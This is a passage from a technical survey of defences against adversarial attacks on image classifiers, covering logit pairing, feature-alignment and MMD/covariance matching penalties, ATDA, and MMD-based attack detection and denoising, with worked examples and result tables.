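$J$ is the classification loss on a mix of clean and PGD images, $m$ is the number of images in the batch, and $z$ gives the logits. Kannan and colleagues hoped the penalty would make the logits depend on meaningful parts of the image, such as the position of a cat's ears. They also suggested trying the same idea on intermediate features.

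The main result was on ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255 and targeted attacks, which try to produce one particular wrong class. The network trained with pairing classified 27.9% of attacked images correctly, compared with 3.9% for the same training without pairing and 0.7% for ordinary training. Pairing helped much less on easier datasets, raising accuracy under attack from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

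The ImageNet attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each, for a total of at most 20/255. The allowed box is 32/255 wide, so an attack that started near one side could not reach the other.

### Two re-evaluations

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. According to the code repository, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, it was a ResNet-v2-50 for 64×64-pixel images. Raising the PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy considerably. Under a targeted attack with up to 1,000 steps, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly, and the attack produced its chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack, for which any error counts as success, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

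Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that the numbers in their paper came from other networks, which they had not released. The test therefore did not directly measure the network behind the 27.9%, but it showed that pairing can slow an attack without stopping it. In the plots of Engstrom and colleagues, the loss around an image was sometimes bumpier for the network trained with pairing than for an ordinary one, and PGD needed more steps to cross it.

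Another weakness of the released network was that its classification loss covered only clean images, so all the robustness had to come from the pairing term. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, therefore trained networks with and without attacked images in the classification loss. They attacked these networks with PGD, tuning its step size and number of steps and restarting it up to 10,000 times per image on MNIST and 100 times on the other datasets. The table gives robust accuracy under their strongest attack. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and the attacks on it were targeted.

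| Dataset and budget | Images in the classification loss | Without pairing | With pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | clean only | 0.0% | 88.9% |
| | half clean, half attacked | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| | attacked only | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | clean only | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| | half clean, half attacked | 7.3% | 10.5% |
| | attacked only | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 16/255 | clean only | 0.4% | 0.8% |
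| | half clean, half attacked | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| | attacked only | 16.3% | 16.5% |

Pairing on its own did about as well as adversarial training on MNIST and slightly better on CIFAR-10, but it achieved almost nothing on Tiny ImageNet. Adding pairing to adversarial training gained 1.7 to 4.1 points with the half-and-half mix that Kannan and colleagues recommended, but brought no clear gain on any dataset with attacked images only. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so a difference of one or two points could be chance. The gain on CIFAR-10 with the mix also came with a 3.4-point drop in clean accuracy. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether the remaining gains were real robustness or appeared only because the loss surface still hindered their attack.

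A variant called clean logit pairing makes the second explanation more plausible. It penalises the difference between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, usually of different classes, and involves no attack. On MNIST it appeared to give a robust accuracy of 62.4% under PGD with the usual settings, but Mosbach and colleagues reduced this to 4.1%. Kannan and colleagues suspected that the variant worked by making the logits smaller. Penalising the size of the logits directly had much the same effect, and the robust accuracy was 70.6% at first but later fell to 5.0%.

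### Small penalties without robustness

Shrinking the logits of the linear classifier with score $2x_1-x_2$ lowers a pairing penalty. At a budget of 0.3, the worst perturbation moves the example point's score from 0.8 to −0.1, a squared gap of 0.81. If both classifier weights are halved, the same perturbation moves the score from 0.4 to −0.05, and the squared gap falls to about 0.20. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the clean loss plus the weighted penalty falls from 0.776 to 0.614. The attack still changes the predicted class, and the margin is still 0.267.

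Shrinking logits at least raises the classification loss. With a penalty on features, there is no such cost. Halve every feature and double the weights of a linear head, and every logit stays exactly the same, on clean and attacked images alike, while the squared penalty drops to a quarter. Repeating this makes the penalty as small as one likes without changing a single prediction. Equal error rates follow from a paired penalty of exactly zero, but a merely small one means little unless something fixes the scale of the features. (Weight decay, which penalises large weights, discourages the trick without excluding it.)

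If a penalty compares only the directions of two feature vectors, through the cosine of the angle between them, rescaling the features can't lower it. But it can still fall without the classifier becoming more robust. In the class swap, an image's feature goes from +1 to −1, so the cosine is −1, the worst possible value. Adding a second feature that equals 10 for every image raises the cosine to 0.98, since the vectors are now $(1,10)$ and $(-1,10)$, yet a head that ignores the second feature still misclassifies every attacked image. All the feature vectors now point in nearly the same direction, and the attack still reverses the small component that distinguishes the classes.

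The penalty can also conflict with classification where two classes lie close together. Suppose an image of class A and an image of class B are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. Then some image $x'$ lies within the budget of both, and by the triangle inequality

$$\lVert g(x_A)-g(x_B)\rVert\le\lVert g(x_A)-g(x')\rVert+\lVert g(x')-g(x_B)\rVert$$

Suppose two clean images from different classes are close enough that the same perturbed image is within $\varepsilon$ of both. If the penalty is zero at every allowed perturbation, the two clean images have identical features and no head can tell them apart. This conflict probably doesn't arise with photographs. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that classes in common image datasets usually lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. But the gap between the allowed perturbations of the two images may be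 narrow. A network that keeps its features constant on both sides of the gap has to change them steeply across it, and a network with limited flexibility may lose clean accuracy instead.

### A clean network as the target, and contrastive losses

VFD-Adv, short for vanilla feature distillation adversarial training, takes its targets from a second network, trained only on clean images and then frozen. If $g_0$ is that network's feature extractor, the loss is in outline

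$$L\big(h(g(x')),y\big)+\beta\big(\lVert g(x')-g_0(x)\rVert+\lVert g(x)-g_0(x)\rVert\big)$$

A cleanly trained network relies partly on features that predict the class well but that an attack can easily change. Adversarial training tends to discard these features. To improve clean accuracy, VFD-Adv tries to keep as much of their information as it can.

The frozen target also discourages collapse. The two distances together are at least as large as the distance between $g(x)$ and $g(x')$, so making them small also makes the paired gap small. Shrinking all the features no longer helps, because $g_0$ has a fixed scale, and giving every image the same features leaves a large penalty. Where classes lie close together, the target keeps their features apart on clean images. However, $g_0$ itself may change sharply within the perturbation budget. The new network then has to match $g_0$ on clean images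 while staying constant around each one, which may be impossible for some features.

Adversarial Feature Alignment deals with close classes more directly. Its starting point is that an image whose features lie among those of another class gets the wrong label, whether or not an attack put them there. The method uses contrastive learning, which pulls features of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. A standard contrastive loss for image $i$ is

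$$-\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{j\in S_i}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

$z$ stands for features scaled to length 1, $S_i$ contains the other images of the same class in the batch, and $\tau$ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences. When the batch contains both clean and attacked images, an attacked image's own original is one member of $S_i$, so the loss combines paired and class-conditional matching.

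If every image has the same features, each fraction is one over the number of other images, and the loss in a batch of 256 is $\log 255\approx5.5$. Separating the classes lowers the loss, so minimizing it discourages total collapse. It still encourages collapse within each class, because the loss is lowest when all images of a class have the same features, which loses whatever distinguishes one cat from another.

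### Robust Alignment

Wang and colleagues object to holding features still in the first place. In their view, a network should notice a perturbation and let its internal response change, as long as the predicted label stays the same. They define robust alignment by requiring, for the output $h_\ell$ of every layer $\ell$ and every fraction $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$h_\ell(x+t\Delta)-h_\ell(x)=t\,\big(h_\ell(x')-h_\ell(x)\big),\qquad \Delta=x'-x$$

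Half the perturbation moves each layer's response half as far as the full perturbation does. This excludes the curved loss surfaces where FGSM is unreliable, but it doesn't make a network robust, since the linear classifier satisfies the equation exactly and still fails at a budget of 0.3. The requirement that the label stay the same is stated only in the accompanying text. Wang and colleagues present the definition as a guiding idea that training cannot optimise directly.

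The first of the training method's two parts comes from an experiment on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues selected the images that the network classified correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could make it misclassify. Weakening or removing the training perturbations on these boundary images hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Doing the same to the other images removed much of the network's robustness. Their method therefore trains on boundary images with a tenth of the usual budget.

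The second part is a penalty. Take two randomly cropped or flipped copies $a$ and $b$ of an image, with attacked versions $a'$ and $b'$, and a random number $\mu$ between 0 and 1. With $p$ for the predicted probabilities, the loss is

$$L\big(f(\tilde x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{JS}\Big(p\big(\mu a'+(1-\mu)b'\big),\ \mu\,p(a)+(1-\mu)\,p(b)\Big)$$

where $\tilde x$ is the attacked image, with the smaller budget near the boundary, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty applies only to images that the network classifies correctly when clean.

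This penalty differs from the definition in two ways. First, it acts on the output probabilities, not the hidden layers. Second, when $\mu$ is 1, it compares $p(a')$ with $p(a)$, so it becomes an ordinary paired penalty much like the one in TRADES. Wang and colleagues draw $\mu$ from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so in practice the penalty often pulls the attacked prediction toward the clean one.

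The smaller budget eases the conflict between close classes in the classification loss but not in the penalty, which uses the full budget even for boundary images.

The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over three runs. Cons-AT is an earlier method that penalises differences between the predictions on $a'$ and $b'$. WRN stands for WideResNet, a larger network than ResNet-18.

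| Dataset and network | Min-max (PGD) | TRADES | Cons-AT | Robust Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92 / 46.74 | 79.67 / 47.62 | 83.42 / 47.72 | 83.69 / 47.94 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 87.49 / 50.96 | 85.35 / 51.88 | 86.90 / 50.83 | 87.54 / 51.76 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56 / 25.02 | 55.39 / 24.51 | 58.53 / 25.39 | 58.53 / 25.65 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 59.95 / 27.27 | 59.51 / 27.71 | 60.84 / 27.74 | 59.89 / 27.81 |
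| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32 / 17.07 | 46.75 / 16.60 | 46.54 / 17.60 | 46.77 / 17.88 |
| Tiny ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 47.79 / 20.00 | 51.14 / 20.02 | 50.12 / 20.64 | 49.32 / 21.30 |

The method gave a real but modest improvement over min-max training, raising robust accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points with clean accuracy about the same or higher. Its lead over Cons-AT is often smaller than the spread between runs, so most of the benefit may come from the consistency penalty that both methods use. The gain over min-max training also looks larger under weak attacks. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18, it was 2.7 points under a ten-step PGD and 1.2 under AutoAttack.

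Wang and colleagues also added their two changes to ReBAT, a stronger baseline that averages the network's weights during training. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 variant, clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. The method requires attacks on both copies of an image as well as the weak attack that finds boundary images, and Wang and colleagues list the amount of computation as a remaining problem.

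### Diffusion features as targets

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, and in learning to do so it develops internal features of its own. Many recent robust classifiers train on millions of images that such models generate. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use the features as well:

$$L_{\text{AT}}-\beta\cos\big(q(g(x')),\ d(x_t,y)\big)$$

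$L_{\text{AT}}$ is the adversarial training loss, which is TRADES in the CIFAR experiments. The frozen diffusion model $d$ receives $x_t$, the clean image with a little noise, together with its label. The small network $q$ maps the classifier's features into the diffusion model's feature space. At test time the classifier runs without $q$ or $d$. The pair here is the attacked image in the classifier and its clean original in the diffusion model.

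This target is meant to address collapse, in which the features of different images become less spread out. Huang and colleagues measured how close clean and attacked features lie, and how widely the features of different images spread. Adversarial training brought clean and attacked features closer but reduced the spread. Diffusion features were more spread out than those of an ordinary classifier and changed less under attack. However, they were not robust enough to use directly, since a linear classifier on top of them resisted only small perturbations.

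The next table again gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbation limits of 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet. ViT and ConvNeXt are newer network designs. The ImageNet networks started from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model.

| Dataset and network | Generated images | Baseline | With diffusion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | none | 84.62 / 55.27 | 89.18 / 57.71 |
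| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12 / 63.35 | 92.32 / 64.09 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 / 67.31 | 93.17 / 67.86 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35 / 71.31 | 95.13 / 72.03 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 68.34 / 35.72 | 69.85 / 36.27 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 | 1 million | 68.53 / 36.52 | 69.95 / 37.43 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | none | 71.91 / 49.40 | 74.53 / 51.77 |
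| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40 / 54.34 | 76.30 / 56.42 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67 / 54.88 | 76.86 / 55.53 |

Clean and robust accuracy both rise in every row, so the penalty does not merely trade one for the other. It added about 4% to training time on CIFAR and 13% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, however, the gain in robust accuracy shrinks from 2.4 points without generated images to less than one point with them. With a million generated images, extending the baseline's training from 400 to 800 epochs raised its robust accuracy to 63.96%, close to the 64.09% reached with the new penalty in 400 epochs.

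Huang and colleagues also checked whether the features had become more varied. They kept only the directions along which the classifier's features vary most and counted how many were needed to recover 99% of its clean accuracy. Without generated images, the penalty raised this number from 14 to 42, so the target does counter collapse. But variety can't be the whole explanation of robustness, because generated images lowered the number from 14 to 11 while improving robust accuracy far more than the penalty did.

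A frozen target separates close classes only if its own features do. Here the diffusion model also receives the label, which probably helps because similar images from different classes can then get different targets.

The choice of target mattered a great deal. Huang and colleagues trained the diffusion model's encoder as an ordinary classifier on noisy images and used its features instead. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% reached with no feature penalty. VFD-Adv may have a similar problem, although its target network and loss are different. On ImageNet, features from DINOv3 and two other image models, MAE and CLIP, made training collapse within a few epochs, even when the penalty's weight was cut from 1.2 to 0.1.

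Huang and colleagues suggest that perturbations disturb these three models' features too easily because the models weren't trained on noisy images. Training on noise isn't enough to make a good target, since the classifier trained on noisy images still did harm. They think learning to generate images is decisive, but they leave open which properties make a target suitable.

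## Matching means, covariances and kernel averages

Marginal matching requires a measure of how far apart the clean and adversarial features are as groups. The measures that take the least computation compare averages of the features themselves, of their products, or of a function that picks up finer differences.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel $k(a,b)$ is a function that scores how similar two feature vectors are. It implicitly maps each vector $a$ to a longer, possibly infinite list of numbers $\phi(a)$, and $k(a,b)$ is the inner product of $\phi(a)$ and $\phi(b)$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the averages of the two distributions after this mapping. If $u$ and $u'$ are independent draws from the clean features, and $v$ and $v'$ from the adversarial ones, then

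$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\big\lVert\mathbb{E}\,\phi(u)-\mathbb{E}\,\phi(v)\big\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(u,u')+\mathbb{E}\,k(v,v')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(u,v)$$

The right-hand side contains only kernel values, so there is no need to compute $\phi$. The first two terms measure similarity within each group, and the last measures similarity between the groups. To estimate the MMD from a batch, one replaces each expectation with an average over pairs of images.

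The linear kernel is the inner product $a\cdot b$. It leaves the features as they are, so its MMD is just the distance between the two means. The Gaussian kernel is

$$k(a,b)=\exp\!\big(-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\big)$$

It equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the width $\sigma$.

Suppose a batch has clean features −1 and +1 and adversarial features −2 and +2. Both groups average 0, so the linear kernel gives an MMD of 0. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the kernel values are:

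| Pairs | Kernel values | Average |
|---|---|---|
| clean with clean | 1, 1, 0.135, 0.135 | 0.568 |
| adversarial with adversarial | 1, 1, 0.0003, 0.0003 | 0.500 |
| clean with adversarial | 0.607, 0.607, 0.011, 0.011 | 0.309 |

The squared MMD is 0.568 + 0.500 − 2 × 0.309, or about 0.45.

A kernel is characteristic if its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic and the linear kernel is not. Even a characteristic kernel can only compare the pooled distributions, so its MMD is still zero in the class swap. The MMD can also penalise harmless changes, such as an attack that moves the features in the example from −1 to −2 and from +1 to +2, further from a boundary at 0.

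### Covariances

Correlation alignment (CORAL) penalises the difference between the covariance matrices of the clean and adversarial features. A covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. The example has a single feature, with a variance of 1 on clean images and 4 on adversarial ones, so the CORAL penalty is nonzero even though the means are equal. But CORAL does not compare the means, so adding 5 to every adversarial feature would leave the penalty unchanged, even though a head with its boundary at 0 would then assign every adversarial image to the same class.

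Using both penalties fixes that problem, but the distributions can still differ. Suppose three quarters of the adversarial features are at 0, one eighth at −2 and one eighth at +2. They have mean 0 and variance 1, the same as clean features split equally between −1 and +1. Both penalties are therefore zero, yet most of the attacked images lie on the decision boundary. MMD with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 does detect the difference, with a squared value of about 0.15.

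### Kernel width and batch size

A characteristic kernel can still be useless for training if its width is wrong. The next table compares the clean features −1 and +1 with two sets of adversarial features.

| Kernel width | Squared MMD, adversarial features ±2 | Squared MMD, adversarial features ±1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.00065 | 0.00011 |

At width 0.1, the kernel value between any two different features is practically zero. Moving the adversarial features halfway to the clean ones doesn't change the MMD, so the gradient is too small for gradient descent to use. At width 10, the kernel is nearly flat over these distances, so the MMD measures little besides the difference in means, which is zero here.

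Halving every feature has the same effect on the MMD as doubling the kernel width. In the example, it lowers the squared MMD from 0.45 to 0.16. A network can therefore reduce an MMD penalty by shrinking its features, just as it can with a paired penalty, unless the kernel width changes with the features' scale.

Averaging over all pairs also biases the estimate upwards, because it includes each vector's kernel value with itself, which is 1. For two independent batches of $n$ images from the same distribution, the true squared MMD is zero, but the estimate is $(2/n)(1-\kappa)$ on average, where $\kappa$ is the mean kernel value between different images. If $\kappa$ is close to zero, the bias is about 0.016 for batches of 128 images and about 0.15 for the roughly 13 images of one class in a CIFAR-10 batch of that size.

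Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, who train a denoiser with the MMD, use an unbiased estimate:

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\big[k(u_i,u_j)+k(v_i,v_j)-k(u_i,v_j)-k(v_i,u_j)\big]$$

The sum leaves out the $i=j$ terms, so it never compares a vector with itself. If $v_i$ is the attacked version of image $i$, the sum also never compares an image with its own attacked version, which is the comparison a paired penalty uses.

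This estimate is extremely noisy with only two images. For the features above, it gives 0.11 if the attack moved −1 to −2, and −1.08 if the attack moved −1 to +2. The second value is negative even though it estimates a squared distance, which can happen with an unbiased estimate.

Covariances are harder to estimate when there are many features. The covariance matrix of 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries, but a batch of 128 images can show variation in at most 127 directions. The covariance matrix of a CIFAR-10 classifier's ten logits has only 55 distinct entries, so matching is much easier at that layer.

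### Adversarial training with domain adaptation

Adversarial training with domain adaptation (ATDA) matches means and covariances at the logits. Song, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*, wanted the low cost of FGSM training without its weakness against other attacks. FGSM images almost always lie at the corners of the allowed box, so a network trained on them sees nothing of the inside. Song and colleagues treated these images as a small, unrepresentative sample from an adversarial domain and borrowed losses from domain adaptation to make up for it. The full loss is

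$$L_{\text{clean}}+L_{\text{adv}}+\tfrac13\big(L_{\text{cov}}+L_{\text{mean}}+L_{\text{margin}}\big)$$

The first two terms are the classification losses on clean and FGSM images, as in ordinary FGSM training. The attack uses the network's predicted class instead of the true label, to avoid label leaking. The loss on FGSM images rules out a class swap.

The covariance term is a variant of CORAL. If $C$ and $C'$ are the covariance matrices of the clean and adversarial logits and $K$ is the number of classes, then

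$$L_{\text{cov}}=\frac1{K^2}\lVert C-C'\rVert_1$$

The next term compares the mean logits $\bar z$ and $\bar z'$ of the two groups:

$$L_{\text{mean}}=\frac1K\lVert\bar z-\bar z'\rVert_1$$

Song and colleagues call this term MMD, but it is the $\ell_1$ distance between two mean vectors and contains no kernel. It is zero exactly when the MMD with a linear kernel is zero. The feature sets $\{-1, 1\}$ and $\{-2, 2\}$ both have mean 0, so only the covariance term would separate them.

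Matching means and covariances would be enough if the logits of each group followed a multivariate normal distribution, which Song and colleagues assume. This is doubtful for a good classifier, whose logits tend to form a separate cluster for each class. A mixture of ten clusters can change in many ways without changing its overall mean or covariance.

The margin term uses the labels. ATDA keeps a centre $c_j$ in logit space for every class and moves it gradually towards the logits of that class's clean and attacked images. For an image with logits $z$ and true class $y$, the loss averages

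$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\lVert z-c_y\rVert_1-\lVert z-c_j\rVert_1}\big)$$

over all the wrong classes $j$. An image at distance 2 from its own centre and 6 from another contributes about 0.02, and with the distances reversed it contributes about 4.02. Since clean and attacked images share the centres, the term pulls both towards the same place. It doesn't match the whole distribution within each class, but it does add the class information that the other two matching terms lack.

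### The original results

Song and colleagues trained small convolutional networks and also added the three terms to PGD training. The table lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing.

| Dataset and budget | FGSM training | ATDA | PGD training | PGD training with the ATDA terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 86.2 / 49.5 | 84.8 / 58.1 | 83.4 / 53.0 | 83.4 / 60.2 |
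| CIFAR-100, 4/255 | 58.7 / 18.0 | 61.6 / 26.2 | 55.4 / 24.0 | 59.4 / 30.9 |
| SVHN, 0.02 | 86.6 / 44.4 | 82.9 / 53.2 | 19.6 / 19.6 | 19.6 / 19.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 90.9 / 7.4 | 85.5 / 68.6 | 85.3 / 76.5 | 83.2 / 75.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the extra terms raised accuracy under PGD by 8.6 points compared with FGSM training, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points. Compared with PGD training, they raised accuracy under PGD by 7.2 points without lowering clean accuracy. ATDA even did better than PGD training on both CIFAR datasets.

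Fashion-MNIST is the exception, because adding the terms to PGD training lowered both clean and robust accuracy there. They did make FGSM training effective against PGD, where it had failed completely without them. On SVHN, PGD training did not converge with or without the terms. Accuracy was 19.6% on both clean and attacked images, as expected from networks that predict the same class for every image.

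Song and colleagues also tested their method with parts of the loss removed. The mean and covariance terms, which match the marginal distributions, together brought most of the improvement over FGSM training. The margin term on its own helped less reliably across datasets, and the full method did only slightly better than the version without the margin term. All versions also included a classification loss on attacked images.

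The mean gap is a poor guide to accuracy on adversarial images. On Fashion-MNIST, an ordinary network had a gap of 2.17 between clean and FGSM images and classified 8.3% of the FGSM images correctly. After FGSM training, the gap rose to 5.35, yet accuracy on those images was 88.8%. ATDA reduced the gap to 0.005 and scored 78.2%. Networks differ in the scale of their logits, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable. But the gap also fell to 0.10 in a network trained with a provable bound on its worst-case loss and no matching term, so a small gap can be a result of robustness as well as a cause.

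The CIFAR-10 results show none of the simpler signs of gradient masking. PGD was stronger than FGSM, and attacks transferred from another network were much weaker, leaving ATDA's accuracy at 80.7%. However, the perturbation budget was half the usual one, and FGSM is a fairly good attack at that size. Training on FGSM examples gave 49.5% accuracy under PGD, only 3.5 points below PGD training.

### ATDA at the usual budget

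Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020) tested ATDA on CIFAR-10 in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, using a ResNet, a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 20 attack steps. The basic iterative method (BIM) in the table is PGD without the random start.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None against attacks | 91.74% | 17.89% | 5.56% | 4.82% |
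| ATDA | 89.11% | 65.77% | 8.02% | 8.32% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 77.21% | 54.12% | 43.69% | 43.78% |
| PGD training | 81.08% | 56.08% | 46.73% | 46.74% |

ATDA had the highest accuracy under FGSM but was hardly better than an undefended network under PGD. ATDA was meant to prevent this kind of overfitting to one attack. Matching the logits of FGSM images to those of clean images evidently did not align the logits of PGD images. A later reproduction, made for comparison with an optimal-transport method, also ranked ATDA below PGD training at this budget.

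Liu and colleagues also projected the features of clean and attacked MNIST images onto a plane, and the results agree with the accuracies. After ATDA training, FGSM images mixed with clean images of their class, but BIM images formed separate groups. Such projections can distort distances, so the accuracies are better evidence.

Liu and colleagues then lowered ATDA's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001. Accuracy under PGD fell from 54.75% to 1.23% on MNIST and from 32.31% to 11.37% on Fashion-MNIST, while accuracy under FGSM rose slightly. They argue that a smaller learning rate should reach an equally good or better minimum of the loss, so the loss must not promote robustness to iterative attacks. This argument isn't conclusive, because a smaller rate can lead to a worse minimum. Still, the matching terms probably contribute little to robustness that depends so heavily on the learning rate.

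To separate the effect of those terms from that of the choice of attack, Liu and colleagues added them to training on BIM images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Accuracy under BIM stayed the same or fell slightly. Accuracy under PGD fell, especially when the terms had a weight of 0.15 or more (Song and colleagues used more than 0.3). Liu and colleagues suggest that PGD's random start breaks the statistical assumptions behind the terms, but didn't test this directly.

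This agrees with the exception Song and colleagues reported on Fashion-MNIST. It doesn't settle whether their 7.2-point gain on CIFAR-10 holds, because Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the combination with iterative training on that dataset.

ATDA is still much faster than BIM training, taking about 9 hours to train on CIFAR-10 compared with 31 hours on the same graphics card. But Liu and colleagues' own method, which spreads the steps of an iterative attack over successive passes through the data, took 7.4 hours and was far more robust. They were promoting a competitor to ATDA, but biased tuning is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

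### Making an MMD test sensitive to attacks

An MMD penalty can be useful only if the MMD is sensitive to the difference between adversarial and clean images. Earlier researchers used the MMD in a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of images could have come from the same distribution, and found that the test usually failed to distinguish adversarial images from clean ones.

Such a test first computes the MMD between the two sets. It then repeatedly mixes all the images, splits them at random into two new sets and recomputes the MMD. If the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the test reports that the distributions differ. Clean images should cause a false alarm only 5% of the time.

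*Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) traced the failure to three causes. One was using a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels. Changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255 moves the image at most about 1.7 in Euclidean distance, while two unrelated photographs are typically about ten times as far apart. A kernel wide enough to relate different photographs therefore treats an image and its attacked version as nearly identical.

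Gao and colleagues replaced it with a kernel that also uses the features of a classifier trained on clean images:

$$k(x,x')=\big[(1-\epsilon_0)\,s(x,x')+\epsilon_0\big]\,q(x,x')$$

$s$ is a Gaussian kernel on the classifier's features, $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, and $\epsilon_0$ is a number between 0 and 1. If two images have almost the same pixels ($q=0.99$) but very different features ($s=0.01$), the combined kernel with $\epsilon_0=0.1$ gives only 0.11. The pixel kernel keeps the combined kernel characteristic, so two different distributions of images have a nonzero MMD even if their features agree.

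Earlier work had also neglected the kernel's parameters. Gao and colleagues choose $\epsilon_0$ and the two widths to maximise

$$\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\text{standard deviation of its estimate}}$$

on part of the data, and run the test on the rest. A large MMD is of little use if it varies just as much from batch to batch. For reasonably large sets, this ratio largely determines how often the test detects an attack.

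The remaining problem was that adversarial images may depend on one another, for instance when an attacker makes four versions of the same photograph. Shuffling the images destroys this dependence, so the MMD values computed afterwards no longer show how much the MMD varies by chance, and false alarms become too frequent. Gao and colleagues instead use the wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the estimate by correlated random numbers to imitate the dependence.

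With these changes, their test had the highest detection rate of the methods they compared on sets of 500 CIFAR-10 images under six attacks, including AutoAttack. It also worked when the attack targeted one network and the features came from another.

Gao and colleagues then tried to evade the test. An ordinary PGD attack fooled the classifier on every image. When the attack also had to keep the test statistic low, it fooled the classifier on only 61.34% of them, and the test still detected the images. Trying to evade the test therefore weakens an attack, though 61% is still a high error rate. The test also has an advantage over a training penalty or a fixed detector because it refits its kernel to each set of incoming images.

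The same attacked images can thus have a negligible or a large MMD, depending on the kernel. A low MMD at the end of training is weak evidence that the distributions match unless the kernel was able to detect the attack. Using this kernel in classifier training isn't straightforward, because the network that supplies the features would be trained to lower the penalty.

### Cleaning images with the optimised MMD

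Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues avoid that problem by leaving the classifier unchanged. Like Gao and colleagues, they optimise the kernel. They do this on clean and attacked training images, then keep the kernel fixed while they train a denoiser. Their theorem on the distance between image distributions motivates the approach.

To train the denoiser, they add random noise to attacked images, pass the result through the denoiser and minimise

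$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2(\text{clean images},\ \text{denoised images})+0.01\,L_{\text{class}}$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the frozen classifier's loss on the denoised images. The attack in training differs from the ones used for evaluation.

The same MMD serves as a detector when the system is in use. It compares an incoming batch of 100 images with a set of clean images held back from training. If the squared MMD is below a threshold, the whole batch goes directly to the classifier. Otherwise it goes through the denoiser first.

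The next table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. For adversarial training and for purification, which cleans images with a generative model, it shows the result with the highest robust accuracy that Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues list for the same network.

| Dataset, network and budget | Adversarial training | Purification | MMD denoiser and detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, 8/255 | 87.51 / 63.38 | 90.16 / 55.82 | 94.16 / 67.53 |
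| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 4/255 | 64.02 / 34.96 | 70.74 / 42.15 | 78.61 / 53.85 |

The new defence's lead over adversarial training on CIFAR-10 depends on which adversarially trained network it is compared with. Huang and colleagues' best one of the same size was slightly more robust than the new defence and only a point less accurate on clean images. The adversarially trained networks were also tested with AutoAttack, while the new defence was tested with a PGD attack that averages gradients over the random noise, because this lowered its accuracy more than AutoAttack did.

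Without the detector, the denoiser processes every image, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 94.16% to 85.07%, while robust accuracy rises from 67.53% to 71.76%. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues describe five ablations, but none trains the denoiser without its MMD term, so it is unclear how much of the robustness comes from matching distributions and how much from the classification loss and the added noise.

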